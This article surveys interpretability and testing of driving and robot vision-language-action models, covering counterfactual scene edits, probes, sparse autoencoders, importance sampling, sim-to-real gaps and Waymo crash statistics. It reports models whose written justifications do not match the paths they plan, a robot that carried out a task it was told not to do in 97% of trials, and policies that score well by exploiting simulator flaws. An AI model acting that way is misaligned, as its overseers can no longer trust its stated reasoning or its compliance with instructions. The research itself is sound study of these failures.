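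In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) tested models that write a short justification before they output a path. They erased the object named in the justification from the scene, using software that also removes shadows and reflections, and discarded cases where traces such as the red glow of a tail light remained. This left 425 edited cases across three models. The new justifications consistently stopped mentioning the erased object, which is good evidence that the text depends on the image. However, the paths did not always change with the text. In one example, Alpamayo-1.5's text changed from a nudge to the right to a nudge to the left, while its path stayed about the same.

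Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, turned green lights red and inserted stop signs and pedestrians into scenes, while keeping the car's recent motion and route instruction fixed. This control is important because planners can score well on recorded drives by using little more than the car's own past motion. In one scene, the red light changed the planned path from driving on to a full stop.

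Removing objects at random can also reveal that a model relies on the wrong ones. In simulations reported in *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (Jeon, Kim and colleagues, 2026), driving policies performed worse after the researchers removed other vehicles, which should have made driving easier. The policies evidently relied on vehicles that were irrelevant to the right action.

The main weakness of scene editing is that an edited image is an unfamiliar input. If the car's behaviour changes, the cause may be a smudge left by the editing software. Engineers can check for this by making a similarly sized edit to something irrelevant, such as a parked bicycle behind a fence.

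### Information inside the network

Other techniques examine a network's internal numbers, which some failure detectors also use. A probe is a simple classifier that engineers train on these numbers to predict a fact about the scene, such as where the car in front will be in two seconds. If the probe succeeds, the numbers contain that information.

A probe may succeed only because the answer is easy to compute from the input. Jeon and colleagues controlled for this by training the same kind of probe on the raw input and subtracting its score. Their probes predicted which of 64 grid cells a nearby vehicle would occupy one to four seconds later. Probes trained on the driving policies' activations scored higher than those trained on the raw input, but most of the gain came from simple cases such as vehicles driving straight. In near-collisions, the policies often formed a prediction about the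 dangerous vehicle too late.

The researchers then changed the internal numbers to encode the correct prediction, and the car's plan shifted towards a safer path. This suggests that the plan depends on the prediction. The evidence is indirect, because the researchers used another probe to read the plan from inside the network and did not measure how the correction affected actual driving.

Without such an intervention, a probe can suggest that a model uses information that it contains but ignores. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026) studied five vision-language-action models for robots. Probes identified the type of instruction a model had received with over 99% accuracy, but the models often ignored the instruction when the scene suggested a task. When the researchers told one model, π₀.₅, not to do a task, it still completed the task in 97% of 30 trials.

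*Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that linear probes can recover a robot's state and actions from the model's internal activations, and changing those activations can steer the robot, in simulation and on hardware.

### Sparse features

Engineers can only build a probe for something they have thought of. A sparse autoencoder looks for patterns without being given labels. It is a second network that rewrites a layer's internal numbers h as a combination of a few patterns from a learned dictionary:

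$$h\approx\sum_i z_i d_i$$

Each d_i is a pattern, or feature, and z_i is its strength, which is zero for most features at any one time. Engineers name each feature after looking at the scenes in which it is strongest, for example "car ahead". They can then test its influence by subtracting z_i d_i from h and running the rest of the model.

In *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) did this with two robot models in simulation. They selected features whose strength changed at key moments, such as when the gripper closed, and removed them one at a time. As a control, they removed randomly chosen features. The table shows the average task success for one layer in each part of the models.

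| Part of the model | No removal | Selected feature removed | Random feature removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, last layer | 68.0% | 48.8% | 68.7% |
| π₀.₅, vision and language part | 96.8% | 94.2% | 95.8% |
| π₀.₅, action part | 96.4% | 0.8% | 73.0% |

The OpenVLA result is the clearest, because the selected features mattered and the random ones did not. In the action part of π₀.₅, almost any strong feature was essential, so removing one reveals little about its specific role. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that the meaning of individual features remains unclear. In another test, strengthening a feature from the random group made the robot lift a bowl 6 centimetres higher.

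A dictionary can also look accurate while omitting something essential. In a middle layer of OpenVLA, the dictionary captured 99.9% of the variance in the internal numbers, but replacing those numbers with its reconstruction cut the success rate from 68% to zero. OpenVLA chooses each movement from a fixed set of steps, so a tiny error can make it choose the wrong one, and such errors build up.

Gagvani and colleagues tested whether features in a driving model that respond to a reason for stopping also cause braking. They measured how strongly each feature responded to an added pedestrian, stop sign or red light, then strengthened the feature directly and measured the change in braking. The two measurements had the same direction in 61% of cases, compared with 50% expected by chance. Their correlation was 0.17, so a feature's visual response is a weak guide to its effect on braking, accounting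 for only about 3% of the variation.

Grant and colleagues obtained much larger effects by transferring whole sets of internal numbers. They recorded the numbers while a real robot arm did one task, then inserted them while the arm was supposed to do another. The arm did the recorded task in 26 of 26 runs for transfers in one direction between the tasks and 18 of 26 in the other. With random changes of the same size, it did so in 0 of 25 and 1 of 23 runs, respectively.

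They then moved the object 10 to 15 centimetres from its position in the recorded task. In all 50 runs, the arm reached for the old position. The inserted numbers apparently encoded a place in the workspace rather than the object. This explanation correctly predicts where the arm will go when the numbers are inserted. Without the insertion, the arm found the moved object, so the result does not mean that the robot normally ignores where things are.

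In their experiments, removing a single feature had no effect in 28% to 92% of the combinations of concept and task, depending on the case, probably because several features carried the same information. The same problem arises with the pedestrian and the car ahead, where removing one of two sufficient causes changes nothing.

### Written reasoning

Some recent driving models produce text such as "slow down for the pedestrian" before outputting a path. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, distinguish faithful reasoning from functional reasoning, which improves the driving but may not be faithful.

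Manalu and colleagues tested faithfulness by editing the text and leaving the images alone. Any change of wording can disturb a model, so they also measured the effect of a paraphrase with the same meaning and subtracted it:

$$\Delta = D(\text{edited text}) - D(\text{paraphrase})$$

where D is the average distance between the new path and the original one. To put the result in proportion, they compared it with the effect of blanking the cameras.

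Rewriting the decision in Alpamayo-1.5's text moved the path by an extra 0.64 metres on average, 19% of the effect of blanking the cameras. For another model, ORION, the same edit had no more effect than a paraphrase. Deleting the text or replacing it with meaningless filler had a larger effect on ORION and a third model, AutoVLA, than changing its meaning did (an average of 16% of the effect of blanking the cameras, compared with 3%).

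A weak response to edited text can be safe. If someone changes the text to "the path is clear" while the cameras show a pedestrian, the car should brake anyway. But if the car would brake whatever the text contained, the text is not why it brakes, and engineers can't rely on it to predict what the car will do next time.

Manalu and colleagues also compared unedited text with the path that followed it. AutoVLA's path ended on the side given in its text in 187 of 202 scenes. The path matched the text in only 71 of 155 scenes for Alpamayo-1.5 and 59 of 121 for the earlier Alpamayo-R1, about as often as expected by chance.

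The Alpamayo figures may exaggerate the problem. The test classifies each path only by whether it ends to the left or right of the car's starting direction, and Alpamayo's text often describes small nudges within a lane. On a road that bends left with a radius of 500 metres, a car is 3.6 metres to the left after driving 60 metres, so a car that nudges half a metre to the right would still count as having gone left. AutoVLA's left and right paths ended 7 metres apart at the median, which suggests that many of them were full turns and easier to classify. Measuring each path relative to the lane would show whether the Alpamayo figures are exaggerated.

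Foutter and colleagues studied the effects of training a model further to produce better paths. For 200 scenes, an annotator compared the text Alpamayo produced before this training with the text it produced afterward. The paths often improved even when the text was no better or had become worse. Training on results alone therefore does little to keep a model's text faithful.

They then trained a second model, Pinocchio, to check whether the description fits the scene, the justification follows from the description, the decision follows from the justification, and the path fits both the decision and the justification. Using these checks as a training reward improved their faithfulness score by 18% over training on path error alone. It also made the model 1.6 times as responsive to rare events in edited scenes as a leading existing model. The second result is more convincing, because a model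 could learn to write consistent text while still choosing its path in some other way. Foutter and colleagues prove that a faithful model must pass ideal versions of these checks, but they point out that passing does not prove faithfulness.

### Whether explanations help people notice errors

Even a faithful explanation is of little use to people if it doesn't help them tell when the system is wrong. Most experiments on whether explanations help people do this use tasks that ordinary volunteers can do, so they provide only indirect evidence about engineers or safety drivers.

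*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) reports a series of experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with help from a model. Some people saw a simple model with two inputs and visible weights, while others saw more inputs or no weights. Those with the simple, visible model were better at predicting its output but no better at following its advice when it was good. Seeing the weights also made people worse at correcting the model's large errors on unusual apartments. The researchers attribute this to information overload.

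*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2022) tested explanations of image classifiers on nearly 1,000 people. The explanations led people to trust the classifiers' predictions even when the predictions were wrong, and people could not reliably use the explanations to tell right predictions from wrong ones. This is a serious problem for any plan in which a person watches a car's heat maps and takes over when something looks odd.

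Explanations helped more in a driving simulator. In *Why did my car just do that?*, Koo, Kwac and colleagues (2015) gave 64 people a simulated car that braked automatically and announced its braking in different ways. Drivers who heard only what the car was doing ("The car is braking") drove poorly. Those who heard only the reason ("Obstacle ahead") drove better and preferred the message. Hearing both led to the safest driving but annoyed people. The researchers wrote these messages themselves, so the study shows the value of a correct reason but not what happens when a learned component generates a wrong one.

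### The dispute over interpretability

In *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions and use interpretable models instead*, Rudin (2019) argues that developers should not use opaque models for high-stakes decisions if they can avoid it. She points out that an explanation added afterwards cannot match the model perfectly, because it would then be the model itself. If an explanation is right 90% of the time, users do not know which 10% of cases it gets wrong. She also disputes the claim that interpretable models are generally less accurate, especially when the inputs are meaningful quantities.

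The readable model for the cable-trenching robot supports Rudin's side. Scaramuzza and Tamburri took seven hypotheses about the force peaks from four experts and tested them by checking whether the fitted coefficient for each had a stable and sensible sign. Adding this knowledge halved the false alarms, so understanding and performance improved together in this case.

Perception is harder to make interpretable because its inputs are pixels. Some image classifiers explain a decision by showing similar parts of training images, which Rudin presents as a way forward. An engineer could see that the network matched a patch in the fog to a pedestrian's legs in a training image, but nobody can read how the network computed that similarity. HIVE included two such classifiers and found that people judged the similarity of image parts differently from the classifiers. An interpretable planner that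 works from an object list is more realistic, though it inherits the errors of the perception network that produced the list.

*Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (London, 2019) argues, by contrast, that careful testing of accuracy and reliability matters more than an explanation. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they still use lithium without fully understanding it. Plausible theories have also led doctors to use harmful treatments.

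His argument is strongest where testing can show whether a system works. A drug's molecule doesn't change, and doctors can often observe its main effects in a trial of manageable size. A car's software may change every month, and showing that its death rate matches the American average takes 275 million miles of driving without a death. Where failures are frequent enough to count and conditions are stable, engineers can reasonably rely on measured reliability without an explanation. Understanding the network would help them with rare failures in new conditions, but this is also where they have the least evidence that their explanations are correct.

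In *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare*, Jia, McDermid and colleagues (2022) conclude that explanations are valuable evidence but not sufficient to assure safety. They examined a system that advises on when to take patients off mechanical ventilation, and showed where explanations could support the argument that the system is safe. For instance, clinicians can check whether the inputs that influence the advice make medical sense.

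The experiments on cars and robots fit this middle position best. They uncovered real faults, such as late predictions of dangerous vehicles, but none produced an explanation that engineers could trust in untested conditions. If a car fails in one scene in a million, an explanation that correctly predicts its behaviour in 99.9% of scenes could still miss every failure, because the failures could all fall in the other 0.1%.

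### What different uses require

Wrong explanations do the least harm in debugging, because engineers can test a suspected fault before they act on it. If three out of ten suggestions are right, the other seven only waste time. Motzkus and Bernhard found that removing the rear camera from a planner called iPad changed none of its internal features, so the planner was apparently not using that camera. In another planner, GTRS, they found that "car ahead" features influenced the score for obeying traffic lights, probably because cars often queue at lights. GTRS scored 99.9% for obeying traffic lights on the benchmark, so ordinary testing did not reveal this dependence.

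Showing that a repair worked takes stronger evidence than suspecting a fault. Motzkus and Bernhard removed three features that seemed harmful, and the overall driving score rose from 0.50 to 0.59. But the car also made less progress along its route, so it may have just become more cautious. They report no comparison with removing random features, and changing the settings of the same type of dictionary was enough to move the score between 0.42 and 0.55. Without such a comparison, it is hard to know whether they fixed the fault they had identified.

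In hazard analysis, engineers can use an explanation to add a danger to the list but should not use it to remove one. The traffic-light finding is a good reason to test red lights with no car ahead, even if it later turns out to be wrong, since a false alarm would only lead to some extra tests. If a heat map highlights the pedestrian, engineers still have to test whether the car brakes for pedestrians on an empty road, because false reassurance could leave a deadly fault in place.

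Reconstructing an incident requires an explanation that is correct for that one event. Investigators need the exact software version and the recorded inputs so that they can rerun the network and check that it gives the same output. They can then remove candidate causes separately and together. Written reasoning from the car's log may suggest candidates, but investigators should not treat it as a reliable account of why the car acted, because some models' text is only loosely connected to the paths they plan. A rerun becomes less reliable after the first changed action, because other road users would have reacted differently.

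An operator needs an explanation that is correct, quick to grasp and early enough to act on. The trenching robot's crew has up to three minutes before a force peak. Replays of recorded projects suggest that acting on the model's recommendations would cut unproductive time by 11%, but they did not test how a crew would respond. A car at 50 km/h travels 42 metres in three seconds, so a safety driver has no time to study a heat map. Given the human studies, a short, reliable reason is more promising than a detailed picture of the network's internals.

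The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 concept paper on machine learning also sets separate objectives for explanations meant for developers and investigators and those meant for people using the system in operation. Explanations for users must be understandable, relevant and well timed.

Interpretability also matters to certification engineers in aviation. AVSI's *AFE 87* (2020), from a project whose members included Airbus, Boeing, NASA and the American aviation regulator, notes that existing methods require explicitly specified behaviour that engineers can trace down to the source code. Current explanations do not restore this traceability for a trained network, because they cover only selected features or decisions. The report makes recommendations on interpretability, which it discusses alongside data quality and robustness, but it also turns to runtime monitors to keep a network's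 behaviour within bounds. It expects the first learned components in commercial aircraft to stop learning before they enter service, which would at least prevent changes in the network from making an explanation out of date.

Cars receive updates more often, so their engineers need a way to keep track of what they still understand. Dykstra (2026), in *Accountable partial understanding*, proposes rules for this, although his examples are mainly software agents. He accepts that people will only partly understand such systems, and asks them to record the limits of their understanding, the evidence and assumptions behind it, the remaining unknowns and the person responsible. For the car at the crossing, the record might state that version 12 brakes for pedestrians even when no car is ahead, that engineers tested this in 400 daytime scenes, and that nobody has tested it in fog. When developers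 release version 13, the entry lapses until someone repeats the tests.

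## Stress tests in simulation and on robots

Developers run many driving tests in a simulator, a program that models the road, the traffic, the sensors and the car's movements. Repeating 400 tests on a track after every software update is slow, and some tests, such as sending a pedestrian in front of a car in dense fog, are too dangerous to run with real people. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* that engineers can use simulators to repeat rare or dangerous situations and run many copies at once, at lower cost than on the road. Engineers can also change the fog while keeping everything else the same.

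Engineers can use a simulator to test the whole car, not only its neural networks, and see whether errors build up or are corrected. A network that misses a pedestrian in one image may detect them in the next, in time for the car to brake. Partly for this reason, the inputs that cause failures in tests on recorded images can differ from those that cause failures in tests of the whole car.

### Estimating a rare failure rate

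Suppose dense fog is present in 1 of every 1,000 encounters with a pedestrian, and the pedestrian steps out suddenly in 1 of every 100. If the two are independent, both happen in 1 encounter in 100,000. Suppose also that the car hits the pedestrian in a fifth of those encounters and in no others. The true collision rate, which the engineers do not know, is then 2 per million encounters.

A simulation of 10,000 random encounters has a 98% chance of producing no collisions. The estimated collision rate would then be zero, which, as *Safe Start* (2026) notes, gives no idea of the true rate's size. Importance sampling avoids this problem by simulating the dangerous conditions more often and then correcting the estimate for the oversampling.

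1. The engineers make fog and stepping out each occur in half of the simulated encounters, so both occur in about 2,500 of the 10,000.
2. They count the collisions, of which there are about 500.
3. They give each collision a weight, which is the real probability of its conditions divided by their probability in the simulation. Here that is 0.00001 / 0.25 = 0.00004.
4. They add up the weights and divide by the number of runs. The result is 500 × 0.00004 / 10,000, or 2 in a million.

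In general, if condition x has probability p(x) in reality and q(x) in the simulation, the estimate from N runs is

$$\hat P=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf 1[\text{run } i \text{ fails}]\;\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}$$

The standard error in this example is about 4% of the estimate. Random simulation would need about 260 million runs to be as precise. The engineers can also reuse the runs for a town where dense fog is five times as common. The weights rise fivefold, and so does the estimated collision rate.

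The method can give a badly wrong estimate if the engineers oversample the wrong conditions. Suppose the car also fails in 1 of every 100,000 encounters in clear air where nobody steps out, for a reason the engineers did not anticipate. The true failure rate is then about 12 in a million. Only 2,500 of the simulated encounters are of this kind, so there is a 97.5% chance that none of them fails and the estimate stays near 2 in a million. If one does fail, its weight is about 4 and the estimate jumps to roughly 400 in a million. The estimate would be correct on average if the study were repeated many times, but a single study will almost certainly be far off.

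Opaque networks may fail in situations that look easy to people. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that over 90% of automated-vehicle crashes happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. A test of extreme cases alone would therefore miss a lot, although the finding doesn't mean that ordinary driving is especially risky, since most driving is ordinary. The paper proposes two tests that an outside body could run without access to a car's software. One resembles a driving test and includes normal situations. The other puts the car in simulated traffic where other drivers make dangerous moves more often than in reality, and uses importance sampling to estimate the real crash rate.

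Real traffic has far more than two conditions. If a scenario contains 100 random events, its weight is a product of 100 ratios, and a few runs with huge weights can dominate the estimate. Practitioners interviewed for *From Research to Practice* (2026) named the large number of dimensions as a key limit on rare-event methods.

### Letting a program search for collisions

Engineers who do not know where a system's failures are can search for them with adaptive stress testing. The method uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to earn a numerical reward. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) describes its use on an aircraft collision-avoidance system, and *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) extends it to cars. In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) applied it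 to the planner of a commercial automated truck.

1. In the simulation, a car cuts in front of the truck. At every time step, the planner receives the car's position with an error added.
2. An error model gives the probability of each error. Along the road, errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 metre plus 2% of the distance, which makes 2 metres for a car 50 metres ahead.
3. The search program chooses the errors. Its reward is higher for more probable errors, and it pays a penalty if the run ends without a collision. The penalty shrinks as the vehicles come closer to each other, so near misses guide the program towards collisions.
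4. The program adjusts its choices as the runs accumulate, until it regularly produces collisions.

Warner and colleagues ran 2,000 simulations with random errors and saw no collisions. By the zero-failure rule, this shows with 95% confidence only that the collision rate is below about 1 in 670. After 1,000 training runs, the search program caused a collision in 94.6% of 300 further runs. A second method, which repeatedly trains a generative model on the most dangerous error sequences so far, caused nine collisions in 300 runs, but the errors behind them were much more probable, with an average log-probability of −1,491 compared with −2,870 for the search program. In four of the nine, the truck would have had to brake harder than it physically could to avoid the collision. Warner and colleagues attribute the other five to the planner.

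Both methods selected the errors, so neither percentage is a crash rate. A bell curve also allows errors of any size, so a collision may depend on a sequence of errors that a working sensor would almost never produce. Searches that control other drivers have a similar problem. According to *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026), existing methods often leave out the emergency braking or swerving that real drivers attempt, which makes the simulated crashes unrealistically aggressive.

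### Comparing simulated failures with real ones

A simulator can miss failures that happen in reality, which creates false confidence, or produce failures that don't happen in reality, which creates false alarms. Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, observed both with a small-scale car on indoor tracks. They tested one driving system in which a neural network steers directly from camera images, and another that detects obstacles by lidar and plans a path around them. They ran the same tests with the real car, in full simulation, and in mixed reality, where the real car drives on real sensor data with virtual objects added. The table shows how many runs ended in a collision or off the road.

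| Test | Real car | Full simulation | Mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera system, obstacles on and after a bend | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Lidar system, obstacles on and after a bend | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Camera system, unfamiliar room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

The researchers also used the Fréchet distance to measure how far each path was from the real one. This is the length of the shortest lead that would let a person walk one path and a dog the other without either turning back. The track was only 4 metres square, and for the camera system near the bend, the distance was 3.25 metres in full simulation and 0.30 metres in mixed reality.

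With so few runs, a split as uneven as 4 to 0 would occur about 8% of the time even if the lidar system failed equally often in simulation and reality. A follow-up test makes chance a less likely explanation. When the researchers gave the lidar system the obstacles' true positions, the real car completed all eight runs, so the failures came from perception errors that the simulator did not reproduce. Developers interviewed for *In the Driver's Seat* (2026) also reported that a simulator good enough for testing a planner may be unsuitable for testing perception.

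*SO-101 Bench* (Hickok, 2026) is a larger comparison of five control systems on a low-cost robot arm. The systems, all trained without real data from this set-up, handled household objects in 45 arrangements. Hickok reproduced each simulated arrangement on a real table by projecting the simulated objects' outlines into the overhead camera's view. The strongest system was a language model, GPT-6.1 Sol, which writes control code and leaves grasping to a learned policy, Galaxea 0.5.

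| Control system | Successes in simulation (of 45) | Successes on the real arm (of 45) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol with Galaxea 0.5 | 38 | 29 |
| Galaxea 0.5 alone | 30 | 24 |
| GR00T N1.7 | 25 | 11 |
| π₀.₅ | 22 | 8 |
| MolmoAct2 | 11 | 7 |

The simulator ranked the five systems correctly, which would happen by chance once in 120 times. But it overestimated every success rate, by 9 to 31 percentage points. In 57 of the 225 pairs of runs, the robot succeeded only in simulation, and in 10 it succeeded only in reality. One cause was that the real plastic bin was much lighter than the simulated one, so the arm knocked it out of place more easily.

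A developer choosing between two systems can therefore learn a lot from such a simulator, but a safety claim depends on the failure rate itself. Other simulators may not even rank systems correctly. Hickok cites a retest of one, SIMPLER, in which its ranking of five policies agreed only weakly with the ranking on real robots.

The gap between simulated and real performance varies between projects. *UniBYD* (2025) reports success rates above 95% in simulation and an average of 62% on a real robot hand. In *Object-Centric Residual RL for Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real VLA Enhancement* (2026), robots made the same kinds of mistakes in both settings, such as hovering above a cube, and corrections learned in simulation also worked on the real robot. Training in a simulator can widen the gap. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) warns that a policy may score well by exploiting errors in the simulator's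 physics.

Little evidence shows which differences matter. Of the 235 studies of automated driving in the 2026 survey, only 61 reported more than one kind of measurement, such as both image quality and safety outcomes. Even those may not show that a particular flaw in the images changes the result of a test.

### Robots in altered scenes

Researchers often test vision-language-action models on a set of simulated tabletop tasks called LIBERO. Many models succeed in over 90% of runs. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced 10,030 variants of these tasks, each with one of seven kinds of change. The table shows success rates under five of these kinds of change for two models tested in that paper and a newer one from *ΔWAM* (2026).

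| Change | OpenVLA-OFT | π₀ | ΔWAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.1% | 94.2% | 98.2% |
| Camera position or angle | 56.4% | 13.8% | 60.9% |
| Robot's starting pose | 31.9% | 6.0% | 96.2% |
| Wording of the instruction | 79.5% | 58.8% | 91.2% |
| Lighting | 88.7% | 85.0% | 86.8% |
| Object layout | 74.2% | 68.9% | 58.4% |

Some of the changes are large, such as doubling the camera's distance or moving it up to 75 degrees around the scene, so a lower score is not surprising. Still, the drop is big enough to cast doubt on using the original score to predict performance in a workshop where someone might bump the camera. When Fei and colleagues applied changes to OpenVLA-OFT in pairs, the model did worse than its results on the single changes would predict if their effects were independent. Testing one change at a time can therefore make a robot look more robust than it is.

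Further tests suggest that rewording has only a mild effect because models make little use of the instruction, not because they understand language well. When Fei and colleagues deleted the instruction, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well as before on one group of tasks. When Fei and colleagues asked for the tomato sauce instead of the alphabet soup, success fell almost to zero, and models tended to carry out the original task. In the experiments on explanations, π₀.₅ similarly ignored instructions not to do a task.

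Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) explain in *LIBERO-PRO* that a model can score over 90% on LIBERO by repeating familiar movements, because the test scenes differ from the training scenes only by tiny shifts in where objects start. When they moved the target object by more than 0.2 simulator units, the success rates of OpenVLA and π₀ dropped to zero. π₀.₅ still had some success up to about 0.4 units. The failing arms reached for the place where the object had been during training.

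The models that Fei and colleagues tested failed almost completely when every camera image was blacked out, so they were not replaying movements blindly. A better explanation is that they use the images to recognise a familiar scene and make small corrections, but have not learned to find an object wherever it is.

Training on more varied examples helps a model handle the kinds of changes those examples include. After Fei and colleagues trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on over 20,000 varied examples, its success rate with altered cameras rose from 55.6% to 92.8%, but its success rate with altered starting poses rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%.

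Newer models have improved without such training, but unevenly. *StellaVLA* (2026), which shows the model an example of the task, reports average success of 85.1% across the seven changes, compared with 69.6% for OpenVLA-OFT. When the object layout changed, however, its advantage over a similar model without the example was only 0.1 points. The model in *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) reaches 82.1% under layout changes and 69.7% under camera changes. Another, in *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), loses at most 1.6 points to lighting, background or image noise, but its success falls from 88.6% to 9.8% when the camera moves, a weakness that an average over the seven changes would hide.

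Systems built around a language model seem to depend less on memorised scenes. In Hickok's simulated tests, the best learned policy placed one object next to another in 72% of runs with objects from its training data and 18% with new kinds of objects. Across all tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol with Galaxea 0.5 succeeded in 85% of runs with familiar objects and 80% with new kinds. However, on the real arm, the combined system took a median of 197 seconds per run, compared with 38 for Galaxea 0.5 alone, and the arm stood still while the model computed.

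### Deliberately altered objects and the worst case

Researchers also alter inputs to make a system fail. Zhou and colleagues replaced a bottle of salad dressing with alphabet soup and told a robot to pick up the dressing. The robot picked up the soup. When they removed the bottle without replacing it, the gripper still closed where the bottle usually stood. When they replaced the instruction with random letters, the robot fetched the salad dressing anyway.

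In the 2026 verification competition, small image changes fooled traffic-sign classifiers. The changes altered pixels, not signs on a street, where distance and lighting also affect the image. They still show that a classifier can be accurate on ordinary images and wrong on very similar, deliberately chosen ones.

A good average allows such failures because rare conditions contribute little to it. If condition i makes up a share w_i of all scenes and the system fails in a fraction r_i of them, the average failure rate R satisfies

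$$R=\sum_i w_i r_i \quad\Longrightarrow\quad r_i\le \frac{R}{w_i}$$

If a car fails in 1 scene in 1,000 on average, any condition present in at most 1 scene in 1,000 could cause a failure every time it occurs. This may be acceptable if conditions occur at random, because the average already includes those failures, but not if someone can choose the condition, for example by altering a sign.

A rare condition can also persist. One of He and Schumann's taxiing networks failed when there was dirt on certain parts of the lens. If dirt causes failure at 2% of positions on the lens, the average success rate over all positions can be 98%, yet an aircraft with dirt at one of those positions may fail on every taxi run until someone cleans the lens.

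### What a search without failures supports

One avoidable collision refutes the claim that a planner never causes one, if the collision also happens outside the simulator. Under its camera system, the small car left the simulated track in all five runs near the bend, but it never left the real track. A claim about a rate is harder to refute. If a developer claims at most one collision in a million cut-ins, engineers must also show that the conditions that led to the collisions they found are common enough to push the rate above that limit.

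A search may find no failures because the system is safe or because the search is poor. In preliminary tests by Warner and colleagues, the search caused collisions in 96% of runs at one learning rate, the setting that controls how quickly the program adjusts its choices. With the same truck planner, it caused collisions in 3% of runs at a higher rate and at a much lower one. If the planner had been more reliable, a badly tuned search might have found none. Even a well-tuned search can keep finding one kind of collision and miss the others, which Warner and colleagues report as a weakness of adaptive stress testing.

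Zheng and colleagues therefore want every set of tests to come with an argument that it is adequate. They note that activating more of a network's neurons during testing does not necessarily reveal more faults. They would record which objects, relations and interactions the tests covered, and test most intensively near the limits of what each component is supposed to handle. This shows which conditions the tests missed, but only if people can name those conditions.

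Engineers need evidence that a simulator can be trusted. *ROBOGATE* (2026), which maps the conditions under which simulated robots fail, suggests that the kinds of conditions that cause failure carry over to reality better than their exact limits do. Engineers naturally repeat simulated failures on the real machine to check whether they are genuine, but they also need to repeat a sample of the successes to find failures that the simulator missed. In Hickok's comparison, 57 of the 126 runs that succeeded in simulation failed on the real arm.

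## Crash records of deployed robotaxis

Simulations and laboratory trials do not fully show how a machine will perform in real use. Robotaxis, which carry passengers without a human driver, now have a long record of real use. Waymo, the largest American operator, has driven far enough for researchers to compare its cars' crashes with those of human drivers.

### Waymo's figures to June 2026

Waymo publishes data on the 271.3 million miles its cars drove without a human driver through June 2026, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. For each kind of crash, the company estimates how many crashes average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. Waymo includes crashes that were another driver's fault.

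| Outcome | Expected for human drivers | Waymo | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | −95% | −85% to −99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | −82% | −77% to −85% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | −82% | −79% to −85% |

The counts are calculated from the percentages and differences that Waymo publishes. The intervals use the exact Poisson method, which the company uses for its crash rates. Three serious crashes are compatible with a long-run average of 0.6 to 8.8 over this distance. The upper limit of 8.8 is 15% of the human figure of 58, which implies a reduction of at least 85%. These intervals account only for chance, and an error in the human figures could have a larger effect.

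The reduction varies by type of crash. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with 404 expected for human drivers, and 7 with pedestrians, compared with 93. The reduction was much smaller for front-to-rear crashes, with 88 compared with 169 expected, and these make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes.

### How Waymo builds the human benchmark

Comparing all reported crashes by Waymo vehicles and human drivers would be unfair to Waymo. For most of the period, federal rules required robotaxi companies to report even minor scrapes. In 41% of the crashes Waymo reported between vehicles or with objects, no vehicle's speed changed by as much as 1 mph. Human drivers often don't report such crashes. The federal road safety regulator, NHTSA, estimates that 60% of crashes with only property damage and 32% of crashes with injuries are not reported to police.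 Waymo therefore focuses on crashes that cause injuries or deploy airbags, and calculates the human crash rate in four steps.

1. It takes police records of crashes involving passenger vehicles in the counties where it operates, leaving out freeways.
2. It counts the vehicles in those crashes, not the crashes themselves. The average police-reported crash involves 1.8 vehicles, and each Waymo car in a crash counts once, so dividing human crashes by human miles would make people look almost twice as safe as they are.
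3. It gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. These tend to be dense districts, where human drivers also crash more often.
4. For crashes with any injury, it corrects for the 32% that police never hear of, which raises the human rate by 47%.

The fourth step uses a national estimate that may not hold in every city. Without this step, Waymo's reduction in injury crashes would be 74% instead of 82%. The company makes no such correction for crashes involving serious injuries or airbag deployment, which probably makes human drivers look slightly better than they are.

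Waymo's comparison also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car, because police records do not list untouched vehicles. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) describes one such crash from October 2025. A routing error sent a Waymo that was not cleared for freeways onto US 101, where it stopped in the right lane just past an entrance ramp. More than two minutes later, an SUV swerved around it and hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell over 15 feet onto the road below. Waymo's comparison excludes this crash both because it happened on a freeway and because nobody hit the Waymo.

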